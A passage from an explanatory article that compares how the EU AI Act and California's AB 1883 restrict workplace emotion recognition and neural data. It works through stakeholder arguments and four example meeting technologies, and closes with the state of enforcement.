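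Skin conductance could reasonably be included, because researchers use it to track the activity of the nerves that control the sweat glands. But the electrodes measure the skin, so a program has to infer the nerve activity from sweat. Sweat is not neural, and the last part of the definition seems to exclude inferences from non-neural information.

The case for including pulse is weaker, because heart rate is a less direct sign of nerve activity.

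The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have had brain activity in mind. In its analysis of the April version, its example of neural data is a headband that measures brainwaves to detect tiredness in mine workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, listed heart rate and skin conductance under emotion recognition rather than neural data. But lawmakers included the peripheral nervous system in the definition, so it must cover more than brainwaves. Direct recordings of nerve signals in the arm would fit, for example, so the definition need not also cover skin conductance.

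Pulse is therefore probably not neural data, but it's unclear whether skin conductance is. The rule on neural data doesn't mention emotions, so if skin conductance counts, an AI wristband that collects it is illegal even if it shows only a team average. Otherwise, the wristband is illegal only if the employer uses it to infer an individual's emotional state.

#### Arguments for and against the law

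The labour federation argued that AI tools can be biased and may misinterpret cultural differences in how people speak. It cited Verint software that monitored whether call centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report showing which workers the software had corrected most often.

Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected to emotion recognition even where it works. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". It also welcomed the bill's coverage of public employers and small companies, which California's consumer privacy law leaves out.

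Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, warned that a blanket ban would affect useful tools, such as software that detects shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments feared that courts would interpret the bill broadly enough to cover ordinary security cameras, ID badges and programs such as Teams. They also said that some of the technologies sounded like science fiction. The committee replied in its analysis that companies were already selling them.

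These arguments concerned the broader version from April, which also restricted facial recognition, gait analysis, and inferences about legally protected activities. Lawmakers dropped those parts, which addresses much of the concern about cameras and badges but also removes some protection. The labour federation had cited a company that claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index", and the final law would stop an employer from using one only if it relied on employees' emotional states or neural data.

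The business groups' examples mostly involve detecting behaviour rather than feelings. A program can detect a loud voice without deciding that the speaker is angry, and the European Commission's guidelines explicitly allow this. California's law doesn't make this distinction, so employers there will have less certainty until a court or the Labor Commissioner makes it.

### Four systems under both laws

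The table applies the two laws to four systems an employer might use in meetings. "Settled" means that the answer follows fairly directly from the law's text or the Commission's guidelines, whether or not a court has confirmed it.

| System | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband with a team average | Settled: pulse is biometric data. Open: whether averaging avoids the ban (probably not) | Open: whether averaging avoids the ban (probably not), and whether skin conductance is neural data |
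| Sensing chair | Settled: showing only movement is allowed, but inferring a person's emotions from it is not. Open: a team mood estimated from combined movements | Settled: weight is not neural data. Open: a team mood estimated from combined movements |
| Microphone that scores tone | Settled: scoring employees' emotions is illegal | Settled: scoring an individual employee's emotions is illegal. Open: a single score for the whole room |
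| Transcript sentiment | Settled: written text is outside the ban. Open: transcripts of speech (probably outside) | Settled: text has no exemption. Open: when "sentiment" is an emotional state |

Who runs the wristband system also matters. AB 1883 restricts only employers, so colleagues who bought their own wristbands and shared the readings among themselves wouldn't break it. An employer that provided the system might break it even if managers never saw the readings, because the law has no exception for private feedback. In the EU, the Commission's training example might help an employer whose staff each see only their own readings, but it doesn't mention displays for a whole team.

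A sensing chair could be legal if its program only reports movement, such as that the team has hardly moved for 20 minutes, but illegal if the program infers an emotion and displays "bored". Reporting movement is also more accurate, since the chair measures it directly. Even if nobody records who sits where, a vendor would find it hard to maintain that the data aren't personal in a meeting of four where everyone can see the chairs.

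The microphone is the clearest case because the Commission's example of hybrid teams describes almost the same system. A device that measures only the room's loudness would be outside the European ban, and probably outside the Californian one too if it doesn't infer emotions from the loudness.

The laws differ most on transcripts and chat. A European employer could analyse written messages if it complies with the GDPR. From December 2027, it may also have to meet the high-risk requirements, because the European Commission's draft applies them to AI that monitors workers' behaviour, including how they interact with colleagues. In California, the legality depends on what the program infers. If it marks "Great, another reorganisation" as a negative opinion of the plan, the employer can argue that an opinion isn't an emotional state, but that argument fails if the program labels the employee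 "frustrated".

### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the European ban since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision highly fragmented. No fine or court ruling under Article 5(1)(f) appears to be public yet. California's law has not taken effect. The Budapest Bank decision, which relied on the older data protection law, is still the clearest example of a regulator stopping an employer from analysing its staff's emotions.
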